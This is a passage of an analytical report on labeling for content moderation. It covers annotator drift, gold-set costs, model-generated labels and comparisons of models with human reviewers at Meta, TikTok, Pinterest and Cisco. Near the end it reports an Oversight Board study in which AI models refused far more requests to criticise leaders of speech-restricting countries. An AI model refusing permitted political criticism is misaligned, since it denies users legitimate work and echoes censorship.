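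These results don't support a single prediction for content reviewers, who usually get feedback on only some of their decisions. As violations become rare, reviewers who seldom hear about their mistakes might flag too much, while those who hear about every false alarm might miss more violations. A platform would have to measure which of these happens with its own reviewers.

The widening effect doesn't always appear. Albrecht and Spektor (2025), in *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change*, point to studies that found it in judgments of women's body size but not men's. In other work, it shrank or disappeared when researchers added more extreme examples of the rare category. Mixing some clear violations into a reviewer's queue might therefore help keep the reviewer's standard steady, though these experiments didn't test that on moderators.

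Automated labelers can err in the opposite direction. Albrecht and Spektor trained a very small neural network on a sequence in which one category became rare. On a test with the same kind of imbalance, the network found only 61% of the rare items, though 99% of the items it assigned to that category belonged there. The result doesn't apply directly to a model that reads the policy. If such a model judges each post in a separate prompt, it can't compare the post with earlier ones.

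### How steady are annotators?

Studies that follow annotators over time find that their labels often change, though much of this change isn't drift. In *Consistency is Key*, Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2023) had 16 crowd workers label the same items twice, two weeks apart. On 50 items about offensive language, the workers repeated their own label only 74% of the time. The researchers chose these items because earlier annotators had disagreed on them, so the figure would probably be higher for ordinary posts.

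Such a result doesn't show that people became stricter or more lenient. If as many labels change from "acceptable" to "violation" as the other way, the overall standard may be the same. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026) checked the direction of changes with 80 hidden repeats for each of two annotators, who judged whether a rhetorical device in research papers was annoying. One annotator changed three labels to "annoying" and four away from it, which looks like random inconsistency.

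The other annotator changed two labels to "annoying" and none away from it, too few to establish a trend. But this annotator's rate of "annoying" labels on recent papers had risen from 5.6% in one batch to 10.0% in the next, which was labeled on a different day. The rate was steady within each batch. The items came in random order, so a change in content probably doesn't explain the rise. A team should track each labeler's rate as well as the repeats, and choose many repeats from near the policy's boundary, where a shift has the most effect.

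Average agreement over a whole project can hide a decline. In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues, 2026), three native speakers of Setswana labeled tweets as positive, negative, neutral, mixed or unclear. Their agreement, measured by a version of kappa, fell from 0.92 in the first of seven batches to 0.60 in the last, but was a respectable 0.76 overall. Agreement was 0.98 on tweets that all three labeled within a minute of each other and 0.65 on those they labeled more than a day apart.

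This pattern would fit a gradual change in how each person read the categories, but there are other explanations. The longest gaps came in later batches, when the student annotators had exams and deadlines. Two of them also gave longer runs of identical labels, a possible sign of inattention. People who label the same tweet within a minute of each other may be working together in one room, even if they can't see each other's labels.

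Fatigue can appear within a single session. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) examined image labels from 2,571 crowd workers and found 18 whose accuracy fell by more than 10 percentage points between the first and second halves of their session. They were under 1% of the workers, but a small review team with one such person would notice the effect.

Adding an annotator can also look like drift. In *Automatic Evaluation of Mental Health Stigma in Online Communication* (2026), a new annotator joined two experienced ones for the third round and found stigma in 66.7% of the items, while the experienced annotators found it in 30.0% and 24.7%. The new annotator's labels alone would have raised the team's average sharply.

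### Changing the policy to fit old labels

Pinterest relabels its gold set to fit a new policy, but a developer can also keep the old labels and adjust the policy. OpenAI did something like this in October 2025, when it tested gpt-oss-safeguard on moderation examples it had released with a 2022 paper. It gave the models its current internal policies but adapted one of them "to account for subsequent changes". Both gpt-oss-safeguard models had an F1 of 82.9%, compared with 82.8% for Safety Reasoner and 79.8% for GPT-5 with reasoning.

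This is much cheaper than relabeling and lets a developer keep using a familiar test. But it works only if the policy in the prompt matches the rules behind the original labels. Where they differ, the model that follows the prompt most closely loses the most points. The best scores are roughly 17 points short of perfect, and some of that gap may come from such mismatches or from errors in the old labels. The test also can't measure how well the models handle kinds of content that appeared after 2022.

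### Versions, hidden repeats and a log of rulings

A team can make these changes easier to trace by storing each label with its date, the labeler and the version of the policy. When someone relabels an item, the team should keep the old label as well as the new one. The same records can help a team review past enforcement. Meta has been reviewing banned accounts on Facebook, Instagram and Threads, partly to make sure it isn't still enforcing policies that no longer exist.

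Hidden repeats can then reveal unannounced changes. Suppose a team slips 200 old items into a reviewer's queue and 22 labels change. If 11 change in each direction, the reviewer is inconsistent but no stricter than before. If 18 change from "acceptable" to "violation" and four change the other way, drift is much more likely, since chance would produce a split at least that uneven less than 1% of the time. The team should replace the repeats before reviewers learn to recognize them, and test its experts in the same way, because everyone else's scores depend on how the experts read the policy.

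If the experts' reading has changed, a policy expert has to decide which reading is right and record the decision in a log of rulings. For Cisco's ruling that a threat quoted in a news report is not harassing content, the log entry should give the post, the clause in question, the decision, the reason and the date. The team can then search the gold set for other quoted threats and relabel them, and anyone who later sees a drop in harassment on a chart can check whether it began with the ruling. The policy's writers should periodically revise the text to include the rulings, because otherwise a new reviewer who learns the policy from its text alone will apply the old reading.

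## What expert labels cost and how to need fewer of them

The cost of a gold set depends on how many labels it has and how long they last, because a company has to replace labels that go out of date. The company pays for writing the policy, training reviewers, labeling and adjudication, and for repeating some of this work whenever the policy changes.

### The cost of a gold set

One round of labeling costs

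L = N × (K × t × w + d × a × x)

*N* is the number of items, *K* the number of reviewers per item, *t* the hours each review takes and *w* a reviewer's hourly pay. A share *d* of the items goes to adjudication, which takes *a* hours per item at an hourly rate of *x*.

Suppose, using invented figures, that three reviewers paid $40 an hour each spend 3 minutes on every one of 2,000 items. That takes 300 hours and costs $12,000. A fifth of the items then go to policy experts paid $100 an hour, who spend 10 minutes on each. This adds 67 hours and about $6,700, so the round costs about $18,700.

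An item costs $6 when the reviewers agree and almost $23 when they disagree and need an expert. Clearer wording that halved the number of disputes would save about $3,300 a round.

When the first two reviewers agree, a third vote can't change the majority, so the third review is often unnecessary. *Towards Autopilot Labeling for Short Video Content Governance* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes how TikTok uses two annotators for complex or subjective issues and adds a third only if they disagree. If three reviewers split on a fifth of the items, any two of them disagree on about 13% on average. Paying for a third review only when the first two disagree would cut the reviewers' bill in the example from $12,000 to about $8,500. But the team would not find out where a third reviewer would have disagreed with the other two.

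Over a year with c policy changes, the full cost is

total = W + T + L + c × (W′ + T′ + rL)

W is the cost of writing the policy, and T is the cost of training reviewers. W′ and T′ are the costs of revising the policy and retraining reviewers for each change, and r is the share of the gold set that experts and reviewers relabel.

Suppose also that writing the policy takes 100 expert hours. An expert trains six reviewers for 40 hours. Each policy change takes 20 expert hours of revision and five hours of retraining, and the team relabels the whole set.

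| Policy changes in the year | Writing and revising | Training | Labeling and adjudication | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $10,000 | $13,600 | $18,700 | $42,300 |
| 1 | $12,000 | $15,300 | $37,300 | $64,600 |
| 4 | $18,000 | $20,400 | $93,300 | $131,700 |
| 12 | $34,000 | $34,000 | $242,700 | $310,700 |

Labeling and adjudication make up 44% of the cost if the policy never changes and 78% if it changes monthly, with nearly all of that 78% going to relabeling. Monthly changes are realistic, since Chen and colleagues report that TikTok often updates its guidelines every month. They also report that annotators must be retrained after each update before they can produce new labels.

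A team can save most of this money if it can find the items that a change affects. If each of the 12 changes in the example affected only a fifth of the items, as the revision at Xiaohongshu did, the year would cost about $131,500 instead of $310,700. To find those items, the team could have a model label the set under the old and new policies, then have experts relabel every item whose label changed, plus a random sample of the others.

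Models can also help draft policies. *Open-Domain Safety Policy Construction* (2026) reports that the small model Llama 3.1 8B reached an average F1 of 0.792 when given policies that a program had put together from web research, compared with 0.752 when given only the short description the program had started from. Experts would still have to decide what the platform wants to allow, but they could begin with a draft.

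### Why more labels take months

Expert labels are slow to produce, even if more people are hired. Liu and colleagues describe the usual timetable at Meta. After policy makers have labeled a few hundred examples, they spend a couple of months training expert reviewers, who then produce a few hundred labels a week. The labels often need several rounds of review and correction, each of which adds several weeks.

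Going from a few hundred labels to a few thousand usually takes several months and raises the cost of human labeling at least tenfold, so the cost rises at least roughly in proportion to the number of labels. At 300 labels a week, 3,000 labels would take ten weeks on top of the training. A policy that changes every month would have changed about four times by then.

Ordinary labeling is faster than expert labeling but can still cost a lot in total. TikTok's annotators take 35 to 80 seconds per video, and Chen and colleagues estimate that the company spends tens of millions of dollars a month on labeling.

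### What reviewers and specialists earn

Specialist pay varies widely. AITraining.jobs' *AI Training Jobs & Remote AI Trainer Jobs* (2026) gave a median advertised rate of $50 an hour in early December 2026, with a typical range of $35 to $150, based on 3,262 listings. *The AI Training Rate Card*, from the same site, listed rates from $24 to $300 an hour, depending on the platform, for work in law, medicine and finance open to US residents. These advertised rates cover all kinds of AI training work, not only safety labeling, and they don't show how many hours of work people get or what platforms charge their clients.

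Outsourced reviewers can earn far less. *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour* (Perrigo, 2023) covers the pay of Kenyan workers who helped make ChatGPT less toxic. In accounts on longform.social, TikTok moderators reported pay of around £24,000 a year in London, £525 a month in Turkey, and £1.40 to £2.50 an hour in parts of Africa.

Many of these workers also have little time for each decision. The labor rights group Equidem interviewed 113 data labelers and moderators in Colombia, Kenya and the Philippines, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre (2025). Altiorem's *The hidden human cost of content moderation and data labelling*, a summary of the findings, says workers in Colombia and Kenya reported having 7 to 12 seconds per case. Employers judged them on speed and accuracy, and bonuses could be up to 70% of their pay.

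A label that takes 10 seconds at $2 an hour costs about half a cent in wages. One that takes a reviewer 3 minutes at $40 an hour costs $2, about 360 times as much. But nobody can look up an exception in a 26,000-word policy in 10 seconds, and a bonus that depends on speed gives workers a reason to skip the lookup.

Wrong labels raise the real cost of cheap labeling. *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026), a study of how people and models interpret the word "they", paid crowd workers $40.98 per 100 examples, which came to $59.82 per 100 correct labels. A team can calculate this only if it has trusted labels for some of the same items.

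Low wages no longer guarantee that a human moderator is cheaper than a model. In 2022, The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *Behind TikTok's boom* quoted the view that moderation AI "can't compete with $1.80 an hour". At that wage, 35 to 80 seconds of work costs roughly 2 to 4 cents. In 2026, Majumdar and colleagues paid 0.4 to 1.6 cents per Bluesky post for the leading models they tested, though videos take more computing than posts.

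### The psychological cost

The work can also harm reviewers' mental health. *Content Moderator Mental Health and Associations with Coping Styles* (Spence and DeMarco, 2025) surveyed 160 of the roughly 200 moderators at an international company. About 24% had moderate to severe psychological distress, and a third had scores associated with clinical depression.

The 29% of moderators in the group who saw distressing content every day scored about 4.5 points higher on a 40-point distress scale than colleagues who saw it less often. They also had more symptoms of secondary trauma, which comes from exposure to other people's suffering.

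The survey had no comparison group and was done only once, so it can't show that the work caused the distress. Moderators also reported on content they found distressing, and those already unwell may find more of it distressing. But the high response rate makes it unlikely that the results come mainly from troubled moderators being more willing to answer, which was a weakness of earlier anonymous surveys.

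Moderators who used support services had less secondary trauma, though not significantly less general distress, so these services may help with some symptoms. But many TikTok moderators in Colombia report receiving no psychological help, according to OSHwiki, an encyclopedia from the EU's workplace safety agency.

Employers can also have to pay for sick leave, replacement staff or lawsuits. IHRB's *Content moderation is a new factory floor of exploitation* cites reports that more than 140 former Facebook moderators in Nairobi have sued Meta and its contractor, alleging severe psychological trauma. Subject-matter experts who test AI models may face similar risks. *When Testing AI Tests Us* says these testers have to invent ways to make a model produce disturbing material, then document what they see.

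A team that needs fewer labels can therefore spare people some of this exposure as well as save money.

### Training on fewer labels

Reinforcement learning can get more out of each expert label than ordinary fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce the label. In the version that Liu and colleagues used at Meta, the model makes many attempts at the same item, each with its own reasoning and verdict. A program rewards attempts that reach the expert's label, follow the required format and reason well, and training makes similar attempts more likely. One expert label can therefore help to grade dozens of attempts.

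Liu and colleagues compared reinforcement learning with fine-tuning on three of Meta's moderation tasks, using a model with 7 billion parameters. Reinforcement learning on a few hundred examples (661 for one task, 200 for another) often matched or beat fine-tuning on tens of thousands. The small sets were high-quality examples sampled the same way as Meta's ground-truth set, so some of the advantage may have come from better labels.

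The researchers further reduced the number of expert labels needed by looking for items that a model labels inconsistently. They had a model with 8 billion parameters label each of 677 training examples six times, with different amounts of randomness, and then trained it on different groups of examples.

| Examples used for training | Number | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| All | 677 | 0.87 |
| Mixed answers, or all six correct | 601 | 0.86 |
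| All six correct | 566 | 0.79 |
| Mixed answers | 61 | 0.88 |

The 61 disputed examples did as well as the full set of 677, since the difference of 0.01 is too small to matter. The model learns little from examples it always gets right. The published group sizes, which include 76 examples the model always got wrong, add up to 703 rather than 677, but this doesn't affect the comparison.

A team could find the disputed items without any labels by running the model on unlabeled posts and picking out those where its answers are inconsistent. Experts would then label only those posts. In Meta's experiment, that would have cut their work to one-eleventh.

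But the 61 examples leave out everything the model consistently gets wrong. Some of those items may have bad labels, which would explain why they are poor training material. Others may be clear exceptions that the model misclassifies, and an expert needs to see those. Liu and colleagues also tested this filter on only one task.

The method replaces some expert time with computation. On the same task, when the number of attempts per example increased from eight to 64, the share of violations the model caught at 90% precision rose from 17% to 65%. Someone also has to write the criteria for good reasoning, and another model has to apply them to every attempt.

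Choosing informative items to label doesn't always help. Google's expert loop for ads needed only a few hundred labels, but *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues, 2026) found no reliable benefit from four ways of selecting items. A model had already filtered the comments in that study for relevance, so even a random sample contained plenty of useful examples.

### Letting a model label the training data

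Hakimi and colleagues mainly asked whether people needed to label the training data at all. They collected German comments from the TikTok accounts of six political parties and trained small classifiers to detect hostility toward immigrants. The task is difficult because criticism of immigration policy does not count as hostility.

Their procedure had four steps:

1. A language model picked out 25,974 comments related to immigration.
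2. Six crowd workers labeled 5,000 of them. The researchers kept 1,200 comments with three to six labels each for development and testing, and used the other 3,800, with one label each, for training.
3. GPT-5.2 labeled all 25,974 comments. It answered the same two questions as the workers: whether the comment refers to immigrants or immigration policy, and whether it portrays these groups negatively.
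4. The researchers trained four small language models on the different labels and scored them all against human labels.

The table gives macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for hostile and other comments.

| Training labels | Reported cost | german-bert | ModernGBERT | gbert-base | xlm-r-base |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,800 from people | $316 | 0.740 | 0.726 | 0.735 | 0.725 |
| 3,800 from GPT-5.2 | $4 | 0.736 | 0.760 | 0.736 | 0.724 |
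| 24,774 from GPT-5.2 | $28 | 0.718 | 0.771 | 0.759 | 0.752 |

GPT-5.2's labels were about as useful as the same number of labels from the workers, or more useful. When there were more than six times as many GPT-5.2 labels as worker labels, they produced better classifiers in three cases out of four. The exception was german-bert, which did best with human labels.

The reported tenfold saving is probably too high. Hakimi and colleagues divided the $416 cost of the human study evenly among the 5,000 comments, although the test comments received more labels each. If each of the workers' roughly 8,150 judgments cost the same, the 3,800 training labels cost about $190, and the larger set of model labels cost about a seventh as much.

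The classifiers trained on GPT-5.2's labels were also more confident when wrong. Between 11% and 30% of their errors had confidence above 0.90, compared with 2% to 14% for classifiers trained on human labels. A platform that sends only low-confidence items to human reviewers would therefore catch fewer of their errors. GPT-5.2 also flagged far too many comments about border control, which often combine negative language with talk of migration.

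How the researchers asked the question also mattered. In an early trial with a single broad question, people agreed very little (Fleiss' kappa of 0.175). At 3,800 labels, classifiers trained on GPT-5.2's answers to the two separate questions scored 0.018 to 0.050 higher than those trained on its answers to a single question. Splitting a rule into separate questions costs very little and can help both people and models.

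The study compares a model with crowd workers, not with trained reviewers or policy experts. Its results support replacing cheap crowd labels with even cheaper model labels for training, but they don't show that a model would do as well as specialists on a long policy.

Human labels can also help a team choose which language models to use as labelers. *LionGuard 2* (2025) compared six models with six human annotators, picked the three that best matched the people, and had those three label every training example for its classifier.

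Model labels aren't always so cheap. *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (2026), which is not about safety, estimated that the expensive GPT-5.2 Pro would cost about $0.36 per example, assuming 10,000 tokens each. Three crowd workers' votes cost £0.41, while a model run on the researchers' own hardware would cost at most a quarter of a cent.

Companies have reported large savings on routine labels. Pinterest used to estimate prevalence from the majority vote of three reviewers. Tian and colleagues report that replacing the reviewers with a language model cut the cost more than 30-fold and produced labels ten times faster. At the rates in the earlier illustration, three reviews cost $6 per item, so a 30-fold saving would reduce that to 20 cents, about a tenth of the cost of a single review.

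TikTok's savings were smaller because people still label the videos on which its model is unsure. Chen and colleagues looked for the largest share of videos the model could label without making the overall labels worse than those made by people alone. Having the model label that share cut human labor by 27% for sexually suggestive content, 52% for clickbait and 85% for inappropriate promotions.

TikTok would save a smaller share of its costs than of its labor, because it would also have to pay to run the model. Chen and colleagues estimated that a commercial model would cost a third to a half as much per video as a person, which would reduce total costs by 13% to 56%, depending on the type of content. They estimated savings of 25% to 79% for a model run on TikTok's own hardware.

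### Trained classifiers or policy-reading models?

A model that reads the policy can avoid the cost of training labels, but it costs more to run. Majumdar and colleagues paid up to $49, or about 1.2 cents per post, to have Gemini 3.5 label 4,000 Bluesky posts. The longest policy prompts cost the most. Giving the leading models examples of past decisions instead of the policy worked about as well but cost roughly three times as much.

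Suppose a company could instead train a classifier on 20,000 labels at $2 each, or $40,000. Checking about 3.3 million posts with Gemini would cost the same. Majumdar and colleagues collected 1.14 billion Bluesky posts over ten months, or about 3.7 million a day. Leaving aside the cost of training and running the classifier, a network of that size would recover the cost of the labels in about a day, while a forum with 10,000 posts a month would need 27 years.

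Policy changes matter most for platforms in between, because each change means retraining the classifier, as *Summarize, Judge, Refine* (2026) notes. A site with a million posts a month would take more than three months to recover the $40,000. If its policy changed every month and each change required a full set of new labels, it would never recover the money.

Expert labels can be worth getting for accuracy even when they don't save money. OpenAI suggested training a classifier for more complex risks, because one trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still outperform gpt-oss-safeguard. OpenAI gave no scores for that comparison, and gpt-oss-safeguard is small by the standards of late 2026.

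TikTok compared the methods in more detail. The trained classifier learned from 1 million to 5 million human labels for each type of content. GPT-5 received the guidelines without examples. TikTok's own agent read the guidelines one rule at a time, with labeled examples, and could look again at longer definitions of unclear rules. The table gives the F1 scores.

| Labeler | Sexually suggestive | Poor quality | Clickbait |
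|---|---|---|---|
| Trained classifier | 62.2 | 93.4 | 64.1 |
| GPT-5 with guidelines | 56.5 | 80.5 | 60.5 |
| TikTok's agent | 76.5 | 86.1 | 71.5 |
| Classifier, then agent if unsure | 81.3 | 95.8 | 74.6 |

The trained classifier beat GPT-5 on all three types of content. The agent beat the classifier on two, but TikTok had further trained the agent's underlying model on 920,000 examples about sexually suggestive content, unoriginal content and clickbait. The classifier beat the agent only on poor-quality content, which was not one of those subjects. GPT-5 is now well behind the best models, so a newer model may do better with the same guidelines.

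Lu and colleagues found a larger gap between a model given no examples and one trained on labels. On hateful content, the model without examples had a precision of 51% and a recall of 56%, while fine-tuning raised these to 81% and 85%. Their case-lookup system reached 88% and 90%. This system doesn't need retraining when a policy changes, but its stored cases need correct labels.

Combining the classifier and the agent, as in the last row of TikTok's table, gave the best results on all three types of content. It also takes less computing than using the agent alone, because the agent handles only doubtful videos. For about 200,000 videos a day, the classifier alone needs about 11 hours on a high-end graphics processor and the agent alone about 84. A company with enough traffic can therefore justify running both, while a small forum may be better off with only a policy-reading model.

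### Why the gold set doesn't shrink

None of these methods removes the need for test labels. The number a developer needs depends on how precise the results must be and how many rules need separate scores, regardless of how the classifier learned the policy. TikTok trained its classifiers on millions of labels, while its agent used only 96 examples for sexually suggestive content. Both were tested on 1,515 videos for that category.

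Developers can't reuse the training examples to test a model. A model may do well on Meta's 61 disputed items because it has learned from their labels. Those items would be a poor test even for another model, since the researchers chose them for being unusually hard for one system.

Using a model's labels for testing creates another problem. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) warns that most evaluations either treat a model judge's answers as the truth or make only rough corrections, which can bias the results. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) describes a correction based on the judge's error rates. For an estimate of prevalence, it is

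true prevalence = (share flagged − false positive rate) / (recall − false positive rate)

Suppose a model flags 5% of posts, with a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 3%. The corrected prevalence is 2.3%, but it would be 1.2% if the false positive rate were 4%. The developer needs trusted human labels to find out which false positive rate is right. Measuring a rate of 3% to within one percentage point takes about 1,100 acceptable posts, no matter how many posts the model can label.

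Measuring recall is especially expensive when violations are rare, because someone has to look for the ones the classifier missed. Gemini's results on the random Bluesky posts imply that it would flag about 3,300 of 100,000 similar posts, and that 1,800 of those would be violations. Another 900 violations would be among the 96,700 posts it didn't flag.

If experts checked 5,000 of the unflagged posts, they would find about 46 violations. Even if the number of violations among the flagged posts were known exactly, the estimate of recall would range from about 61% to 74% because of sampling error. Most of the 5,000 posts would be obviously harmless and quick to label, but experts would still have to look at them.

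For a team that uses a policy-reading model, relabeling the gold set after each policy change may become the largest labeling cost.

In the German TikTok study, assuming an equal price per judgment, labeling the 1,200 development and test comments cost about $220, slightly more than the human training labels. If GPT-5.2 had labeled all the training data from the start, the total would have been about $256, including the filtering, and the human labels for development and testing would have made up 87% of it.

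## When models label better than the average reviewer

A company could avoid much of this testing cost by having a model label the test set too. That would make sense if the model applied the policy better than the people it replaced. Companies have compared models with reviewers since at least 2023, but the results depend heavily on the standard used to decide which labels were right.

### GPT-4 and GPT-5 against reviewers

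In the method OpenAI published in 2023, GPT-4 labeled examples that policy experts had also labeled, and the experts' labels were the standard. GPT-4 did about as well as lightly trained moderators. Well-trained moderators beat it in every area OpenAI tested, though often by a small margin, according to The Decoder's *Content moderation might undergo a rapid transformation with GPT-4*.

Tian and colleagues made a more detailed comparison on Pinterest's gold set for adult content, again with experts' labels as the standard. The table gives some of their results, which they published as percentage-point differences from a single non-expert reviewer.

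| Labeler | Accuracy | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority of three reviewers | +3.6 | +4.0 | −2.8 |
| GPT-5, balanced prompt | +0.9 | +13.5 | +16.5 |
| GPT-5, prompt for few false alarms | −5.8 | −10.3 | −0.5 |
| GPT-4.1, balanced prompt | −3.2 | +9.0 | +20.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, balanced prompt | −6.9 | +22.5 | +47.7 |

Of the eight combinations of model and prompt, only GPT-5 with the balanced prompt was more accurate than the reviewer. Its small lead depended on the mix of violations and acceptable items in the gold set. The published differences imply that about 58% of the items were violations. In 1,000 items with that mix, GPT-5 would catch about 78 more violations than the reviewer and wrongly flag about 69 more acceptable items, so it would label about nine more items correctly overall.

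If only 20 of the 1,000 items were violations and the error rates stayed the same, GPT-5 would catch about three more violations than a reviewer and raise about 162 more false alarms. The gap would probably be smaller in practice, because ordinary posts are easier to label than those in a gold set. But a model that looks slightly better than a reviewer on a balanced set could still be much worse on live traffic.

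With the other prompt, GPT-5 raised about as many false alarms as the reviewer but missed more violations. The single reviewer had higher informedness (recall minus the false positive rate) than all eight combinations. Tian and colleagues suggest that a team might approve a prompt only if its informedness is 5% higher than a single reviewer's, and none of the eight would have met that threshold.

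GPT-5 dates from 2025, so current models may do better. Tian and colleagues also point out that models are easier to improve than people, because an engineer can change a prompt in seconds and test it on the gold set, while retraining a global workforce is slow and expensive.

They conclude that the models haven't reached the quality of the experts. That is probably true, but this test couldn't have shown otherwise, because the experts set the labels and a model lost a point even when it correctly disagreed with them. Comparing models with experts requires a separate group of experts to judge both.

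### Cisco's comparison of three people and three models

Berlin and Swanda compared consistency instead of accuracy, so their test had no ground truth. Three people and three models (GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1) read the same detailed policies and labeled the user's intent in 392 HarmBench conversations. The table shows how many conversations per 1,000 the members of each group disagreed on.

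| Category | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Non-violent crime | 301.0 | 84.2 |
| Harassment | 43.4 | 37.9 |
| Hate speech | 23.0 | 13.5 |

For non-violent crime, that is about 118 conversations for the people and 33 for the models. The other gaps are much smaller, with about 17 conversations against 15 for harassment and nine against five for hate speech. Almost all of the models' advantage therefore comes from non-violent crime, which is a broad category.

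In 91 cases, most annotators chose one label and most models chose the other. Berlin and Swanda examined all 91 and found two recurring mistakes by the annotators. Annotators often treated the categories as alternatives, so they filed a conversation under "financial harm" and didn't also mark it as non-violent crime. They also reacted to alarming words without working through the policy, for example by flagging a death threat that had no identifiable target.

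Berlin and Swanda think a person can't keep a policy of several hundred lines in mind, especially when they have to apply many such policies to each conversation. People then fall back on intuition. A model rereads the whole policy for every conversation.

This explanation is plausible, but part of the gap may come from how the task was set up. The models answered a separate yes-or-no question for each category. If people answered the same questions, they might stop treating the categories as alternatives, and many of the disagreements about non-violent crime could disappear.

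The other mistake is also harder to judge than it looks. Berlin and Swanda count it as an error when annotators flag political criticism of public figures, which the policy allows. But in an early version of the harassment policy, that exclusion also protected invented, defamatory stories about politicians. People who ignore a rule may have forgotten it or may have noticed that it gives a bad result, and only someone with authority over the policy can decide which.

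### Meta's replacement of reviewers

Meta has acted on comparisons like these on a very large scale. Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) reported in March that the company would cut back on outside moderation vendors and rely on more advanced AI. Heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers*, citing the Financial Times, reported that language models had replaced about half of all requests for human review by the middle of the year, and that Meta planned for them to handle nine out of ten for some types of content by the end of 2026.

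Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) describes the tests behind this change. Meta compares a model's decisions with those of its most experienced reviewers, and deploys the model only if it consistently does better than current methods. In early tests, a system for detecting adult sexual solicitation caught more than twice as many violations as people did and made over 60% fewer mistakes. Another system stopped 5,000 scam attempts a day that no review team had caught.

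Results like the last one don't show that the model has better judgment. A reviewer can judge only the posts that reach the review queue, while a model can check far more. Some of the additional violations may be ones that a person would have recognized immediately but never saw. To compare judgment, Meta would have to give people and models the same posts.

Meta later reported a broader result, quoted in *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026). On average, its new systems made 13% fewer mistakes than people when enforcing the rules and found 10% more violations. These figures are relative. If people's removals were wrong 10% of the time, the models' would be wrong 8.7% of the time, and if people found 60% of violations, the models would find 66%. The quoted statement doesn't give the underlying rates or identify who decided what counted as a mistake.

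That last detail matters because Meta trained the models partly on reviewers' past decisions in appeals, according to heise online. If reviewers who understood the policy the same way also set the test labels, the models would be marked correct when they repeated those reviewers' mistakes. Liu and colleagues, also at Meta, likewise write that their training method can produce classifiers that surpass average human performance and approach expert accuracy. Their standard starts with policy makers' own labels, which protects better against this problem.

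Meta employees gave a much less favorable account to the Guardian in November 2026. Harrison Dupré reports that they said the systems often miss nuance, particularly in languages other than English, and wrongly remove posts. Some of the remaining teams had only half or two-thirds of their former staff, and users found it harder to get mistakes corrected. The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast* relays an insider's earlier complaint that such a rapid change had too little oversight.

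Meta rejects the criticism, but its figures and the employees' experience could both be accurate. Suppose 80% of decisions are about content in major languages, where people make mistakes 5% of the time and models 3.4%. In the other languages, people make mistakes 10% of the time and models 12.5%. The overall error rate is then 6% for people and 5.22% for models, so models make 13% fewer mistakes overall even though they do worse in the other languages.

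Employees who deal with complaints mostly see failures, so their accounts can't establish an error rate. Meta could settle much of the question if it published its results for each language and type of content. Results can differ widely between types of content. At TikTok, Chen and colleagues found that a model could replace far more human labor on inappropriate promotions than on sexually suggestive videos.

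### Why reviewers can't be the standard for a better model

A developer can still find the better of two models when reviewers' labels contain random errors. If 10% of the labels are wrong, the developer would need about 1.6 times as many items to detect the same difference between the models as with error-free labels.

Misreadings that reviewers share are much worse, because a model that repeats them can outscore a more accurate one, however many items are tested. As models improve, more of their remaining disagreements with reviewers will be cases where the reviewer is wrong. The scores then increasingly measure how closely each model imitates the reviewers.

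If a model agrees with reviewers more often than they agree with one another, it may be more accurate than they are. Suppose two reviewers are each right on 90% of items and their errors are independent. They agree with each other on 82% of items, while a model that is right on 96% agrees with each of them on about 87%. But a model that had learned the reviewers' shared misreadings would produce the same pattern.

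A majority vote among several reviewers helps only to the extent that their errors are independent, and Pinterest's results suggest that they often aren't. Together, the published differences imply that a single reviewer caught about 75% of violations and wrongly flagged about 13% or 14% of acceptable items, for an accuracy of about 80%. If three such reviewers made independent errors, a majority vote would be about nine percentage points more accurate than one reviewer, but the actual gain was 3.6 points.

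Either the reviewers misread the same rules or they found the same items difficult, so a larger panel would help less and less.

Agreement among models doesn't prove they are right either, because even models from different companies can share leanings. The Oversight Board, a group of outside experts that reviews Meta's moderation decisions, tested this for political speech in *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026). It asked ten models from Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta and OpenAI to write flyers and poems criticizing governments and leaders around the world.

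On average, the models refused 34% of the requests about countries that restrict speech, compared with 14% of those about more permissive countries. The Board sent the requests from an Australian internet address, so the models weren't responding to users in the restrictive countries.

The study used a small number of prompts and tested whether models would write criticism, not whether they would remove it. But if the same leaning affected moderation, several models could all remove a legitimate post about a king or a president, and their agreement would look like strong evidence that the post broke the rules.

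### A blind test

Experts can still compare a model with reviewers fairly if they don't know who gave which answer. Such a test could work like this:

1. The team draws a random sample of recent posts that nobody has used for training or for writing prompts.
2. The model and a reviewer label every post independently.
3. The team collects all the posts on which the two disagree, and mixes in a random sample of those on which they agree.
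4. At least two experts label the mixed set independently. They see neither the earlier labels nor any explanations, and don't know which posts are in dispute.
5. A policy expert, who also doesn't know the earlier labels, settles any differences between the experts.
6. The team reveals the labels and counts how often the model and the reviewer were right.

The table shows what might happen with 2,000 posts, if the model and the reviewer disagreed on 200.

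| | Experts: violation | Experts: acceptable |
|---|---|---|
| Only the model flagged it | 70 | 70 |
| Only the reviewer flagged it | 10 | 50 |

The model was right on 120 of the disputed posts (70 + 50) and the reviewer on 80. They gave the same answer on every other post, so only the disputes affect the difference in their accuracy. The model was right on 40 more of the 2,000 posts, which makes it two percentage points more accurate, with a margin of error of about 1.4 points.

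To find out which labeler is better, the experts only have to settle the 200 posts the labelers disagree on, instead of all 2,000. They also audit a sample of the agreed posts for mistakes that both labelers make. If they audited 300 of the 1,800 agreed posts and found nine wrong labels, the model's accuracy would be about 93.3% and the reviewer's about 91.3%.

In the table, the model catches 60 more violations than the reviewer and raises 20 more false alarms. A company might welcome that trade for violent threats and reject it for political speech, although the difference in accuracy is the same in both cases.

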